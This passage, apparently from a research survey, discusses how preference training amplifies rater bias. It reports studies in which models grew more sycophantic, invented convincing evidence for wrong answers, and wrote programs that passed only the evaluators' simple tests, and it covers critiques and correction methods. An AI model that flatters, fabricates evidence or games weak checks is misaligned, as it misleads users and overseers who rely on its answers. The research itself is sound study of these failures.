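In the earlier example, a confident tone adds 0.4 to an answer's score and wins 60% of comparisons between equally good answers. If half of the system's answers had this tone before training, and the tone is unrelated to quality, training multiplies the odds of a confident answer by e<sup>0.4β</sup>. With β = 1, 60% of the new answers are confident, the same rate at which raters preferred them. With β = 5 the figure is 88%, and with β = 10 it is 98%.

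The result also depends on how often the system used the confident tone before training. If only 1% of its answers had that tone, a β of 5 would raise the share to just 7%. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about sycophancy: if a system reliably states the facts, whatever the user believes, training has few agreeable answers to amplify.

They then tested how often reward models favour agreement. For questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger sample made agreement more likely on those questions and less likely on the rest.

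The same reward model can therefore make a system more truthful on most questions but more sycophantic on a large minority of them. One system was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect training to amplify the effects of strain on raters in the same way. In their illustration, raters prefer a comforting answer 53% of the time. By the formula above, with a β of 10, the trained model would give the comforting answer 77% of the time, though nobody has yet measured such an effect.

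In a simulation by Horter and colleagues, ordinary training severely amplified the bias in the labels, three-quarters of which favoured the biased answer. The system was right 42.4% of the time before training and 1.8% afterwards, whereas copying the labels would have made it right 25% of the time. When the labels were split evenly, it was right 47.9% of the time. Real raters are probably less biased than those in the simulation on most questions, but a consistent preference is enough for training to make a system favour one kind of answer nearly every time.

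### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first released in 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) ran early experiments on what happens when training pushes a score too far. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a fixed reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model on the first one's labels and then optimised answers against the second. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), as training moved the system away from its original behaviour, the first model's score rose roughly with the square root of the distance and then fell.

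Using a larger AI system did not solve the problem. Larger systems started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports a very similar gap between the two scores across sizes. Skipping the reward model does not solve it either. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preference labels (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*).

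These experiments use the first reward model as the ground truth. They measure the damage from copying that model imperfectly, so any bias in the model itself is counted as quality. Researchers would need questions with known answers, and real people to judge the results, to test whether training exploits the raters' own errors.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Language models either answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for their answers, or wrote programs. The researchers recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. They paid more for correct judgements and did not tell the judges whether an answer or program came from before or after training.

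People approved more answers after training, although the share of correct answers barely changed. The last two columns show how often they approved wrong answers, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
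| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read but often passed all the tests the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not become careless.

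In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on the question-answering results. They examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the passages. The answering model was given only the beginnings, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not identify correct answers, so sounding persuasive was almost the only way to raise the score.

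Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and improving the score no longer reduced accuracy. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the other two versions, partly because each run took eight specialised processors about three days.

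Members of the original team replied in the forum version of the critique that shortened inputs are common and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to read it. This fairly describes some human feedback, but it does not explain why the model answering the questions should also lack the passage. The experiment still shows what training can do when neither the model nor the judge has the facts, but its question-answering figures are a poor guide to ordinary training.

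The programming result is stronger. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' reactions.

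### Measuring the bias again

Training a model can make an old detection rate misleading. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, reviewers caught 70.4% of the model's wrong programs before it was trained and 52.1% afterwards. If 60% of programs were wrong both times, and reviewers also rejected 10% of correct ones, a developer who kept using the old rate would estimate that only 42% were wrong after training.

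A correction can stay accurate after training. In the style example, raters add 0.5 points for each unit of style, however much style an answer has. Subtracting that amount before training removes the bias, and the same correction works afterwards. It fails if raters react differently to extreme amounts of style, or if the model learns to use a feature that the developer did not measure.

Suppose the score also includes 0.5 points for a second irrelevant feature. Choosing the best of 100 then raises each feature by about 1.02. If the developer corrects only the bias toward the first, the second rises by 1.12 instead. Quality still improves, from 2.05 to 2.24, but the uncorrected bias gets slightly worse because it now has more influence on the choice.

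Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough from the score of agreeable answers to stop training from making agreement with false beliefs more common. For a feature that always adds 0.4 points, the penalty would be 0.4. But the method needs a program that detects agreement, and training may reinforce forms of agreement that the program misses, such as a selective account of the evidence. The method also keeps sycophancy at its original level, which may already be too high.

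The same raters may repeat their mistakes when they label the new answers, so the developer has to compare their judgements with known answers or an expert sample again. Wen and colleagues did this for 250 questions in each task, which took 150 hours of human evaluation. An expert sample can take longer. If each answer takes 50 minutes, as it did for the contractors who reviewed code for OpenAI, a sample of 400 answers takes about 330 hours for every new model.

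Some corrections are easier to update. AlpacaEval, for example, uses an AI judge and makes a new estimate for each model of how answer length affects the judge's preferences, but this still cannot separate the judge's bias from any real merit in longer answers.

The Euclid team reports in unusual detail how much work it took to check its retrained networks. Retraining had changed the networks' performance, so in February 2026 the team tested them on a separate 50 square degrees of sky before the main search. Over a month, 796 volunteers made 490,000 classifications of about 60,000 objects, and experts graded 3,100 of them. The test took roughly a tenth of both the volunteers' and the experts' work on the whole project.

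The test let the team convert each network's scores into the share of objects that experts would grade as lenses. A score of 0.9 could correspond to very different shares for different networks. The test also found lenses, but it took substantial effort to check one round of retraining.

### Checkable rewards and AI judges

Developers can avoid some human bias by training on tasks that a computer can check. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often than those of models trained on the weaker rewards. Bias in human preferences may therefore matter much less for mathematics with machine-checked proofs or code with thorough tests.

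An automatic check has to cover what people actually want, though, and it does not help if it misses the same errors that reviewers miss. The misleading programs in the same study also came from an automatic reward, which required a program to pass only the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this reward to imitate people, who typically tried two or three simple cases. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58% of the full set.

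AI judges are another alternative. Shapira and colleagues think their results support using feedback from written rules or AI oversight, because the bias they studied comes from human preferences. Horter and colleagues' simulation supports a limited version of this view. In the simulation, giving less weight to labels that an AI judge flagged as possibly biased raised accuracy from 1.8% to 67.6%.

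The benefit depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. The system's accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four where the judge was close to guessing. AI judges can also share human preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, they favoured sycophantic answers more often than people did. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested were also AI systems that score answers automatically.

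Horter and colleagues had to check the judge itself against known answers. They gave it 20 examples of each kind of bias and reversed its verdicts for the kinds where it consistently misidentified the biased answer.
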